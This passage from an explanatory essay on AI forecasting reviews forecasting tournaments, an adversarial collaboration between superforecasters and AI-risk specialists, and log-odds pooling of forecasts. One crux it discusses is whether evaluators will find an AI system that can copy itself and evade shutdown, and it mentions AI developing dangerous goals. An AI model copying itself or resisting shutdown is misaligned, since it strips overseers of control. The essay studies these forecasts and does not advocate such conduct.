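This account fits the history of radiology well, but it explains less about forecasts of models' test performance, where specialists have more often been too cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor also made some claims in their 2022 essay that were too broad. They later corrected a passage implying that deep-learning researchers believe AI can predict the future accurately. They had meant that these researchers are surprised to learn how inaccurate predictions about people's lives are, and how rarely complicated models outperform simple statistical ones.

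Outsiders, too, can use other people's past mistakes as a reason not to look closely at new evidence. By 2022, anyone who learned about AI from the news had seen decades of exaggerated promises, and one participant in that year's forecasting tournament recalled that many superforecasters suspected the latest progress was more of the same. Specialists and outsiders can both avoid this mistake by asking whether a new claim rests on the same kind of evidence as the earlier claims that failed.

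### What happened when the two sides argued

In the 2022 tournament, the two groups' forecasts did not move closer together, although participants had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments. If one group simply knew more than the other, that much discussion should have narrowed the gap. Karger and colleagues point out that the result would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they don't expect to be proved wrong soon. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

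Lack of time is another, less psychological explanation. The participant who recalled the suspicion of hype also complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions, leaving too little time for the few disagreements that mattered most, such as how powerful AI would become.

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its next study to find those disagreements. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group consisted of specialists recommended by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by other people in the effective altruism movement. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration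 on AI risk* gives the median answers:

| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

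Even the small changes in the forecasts were not all due to the discussion. Of the six people in the worried group who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay more attention to the risks after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding.

The two groups nearly agreed about long-run capabilities. The study defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at mental work in more than 95% of economically important areas, and both groups thought it very likely by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would be far beyond human abilities, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Only the first of these disagreements is mainly about capabilities, and someone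 who knows how to train a language model has no special knowledge of how society would respond.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. As an example of a useful crux, the institute describes a worried person who puts the risk at 25% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the person's estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it does not, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. The two possibilities average out to the present estimate:

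0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Progress in many ordinary capabilities and AI's economic effects over the next few years were weak cruxes.

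Much of the disagreement came from broader views of the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that many of a new continent's large animals died out when humans arrived. Both are base rates, so advice to use base rates could not have settled the matter. The worried group was also readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see a dangerous capability demonstrated.

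*The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* argues that the groups would have come closer together if they had used explicit quantitative models, where each side can change a number and see how the conclusion changes. Nobody has tested this. Such models would at least have shown which numbers the groups disagreed about, but people who distrust arguments with many steps may also distrust a model with many steps.

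Such stubbornness is common outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars in other fields who had run joint studies with their opponents. About 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. The AI study is also weak evidence of how specialists and superforecasters differ in general, because the institute chose participants because they disagreed, and two of the sceptics were specialists.

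### Combining the forecasts

A reader who cannot decide between two groups can average them. Suppose that specialists give an event a 25% chance and outsiders give it 10%. A common method is to average the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If w is the weight on the specialists' probability, p₁, and the rest of the weight is on the outsiders' probability, p₂, the combined probability p satisfies:

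log(p / (1 − p)) = w log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + (1 − w) log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

With equal weights, the calculation is simple. The specialists' odds are 1 to 3 and the outsiders' are 1 to 9. Averaging the logarithms gives odds of 1 to √(3 × 9), or about 1 to 5.2, which is a probability of 16%. The table also shows the squared error that each combined forecast would earn if the event happened:

| Weight on specialists | Combined probability | Squared error if it happens |
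|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.81 |
| Half | 16% | 0.70 |
| Two-thirds (double weight) | 19% | 0.66 |
| All | 25% | 0.56 |

When the groups are this close, doubling the specialists' weight changes the answer by less than three percentage points, so the exact weights hardly matter. The method of averaging matters far more when the groups are far apart. The final forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study were 0.12% and 20%. A simple average of the two gives 10%, while averaging their log-odds with equal weights gives 1.7%. Nobody has enough results on questions like this to say which method is better.

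Weighting cannot correct an error that both groups share. If one group gives an event a 10% chance and the other gives it 25%, every weighted average lies between those figures. All of these averages are too low if the event was more likely than not. This happened in the 2022 tournament, where specialists and superforecasters both thought it very unlikely that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

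Some forecasters push a combined probability further from 50%, because groups with separate evidence should be more confident once they pool it. In the example, this would make the forecast worse. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 would lower it from 16% to 8%.

When specialists and outsiders make the same error, correcting it requires information from outside both forecasts, such as a record of how similar forecasts turned out. If people gave a set of AI milestones about a 16% chance each of happening on time, and 40% of them did, then 40% would be a better starting point for the next such milestone. But this correction assumes that the next error will be in the same direction as the earlier ones. Forecasts of benchmark scores had been too low, but forecasts of how much time AI would save experienced programmers in early 2025 were too high, so raising every forecast would have made the programming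 forecasts worse.

### Questions to ask a forecaster

A reader can put the same questions to a Turing Award winner, a company's chief executive or a superforecaster:

1. What exactly will happen, by what date, and how will we know?
2. How likely is it, as a percentage? What would you have said a year ago, and what has changed your mind since?
3. Which of your earlier forecasts on this kind of question have come due, including the ones that failed?
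4. Which parts of this forecast depend on things you work on yourself, and whom did you ask about the rest?
5. What would you predict if you just extended the current trend, and why is your forecast different?
6. If other people agree with you, did they reach that view separately, or are you all relying on the same report?
7. What would it cost you to say the opposite in public?
8. What could happen in the next twelve months that would change your probability, and what would you change it to?
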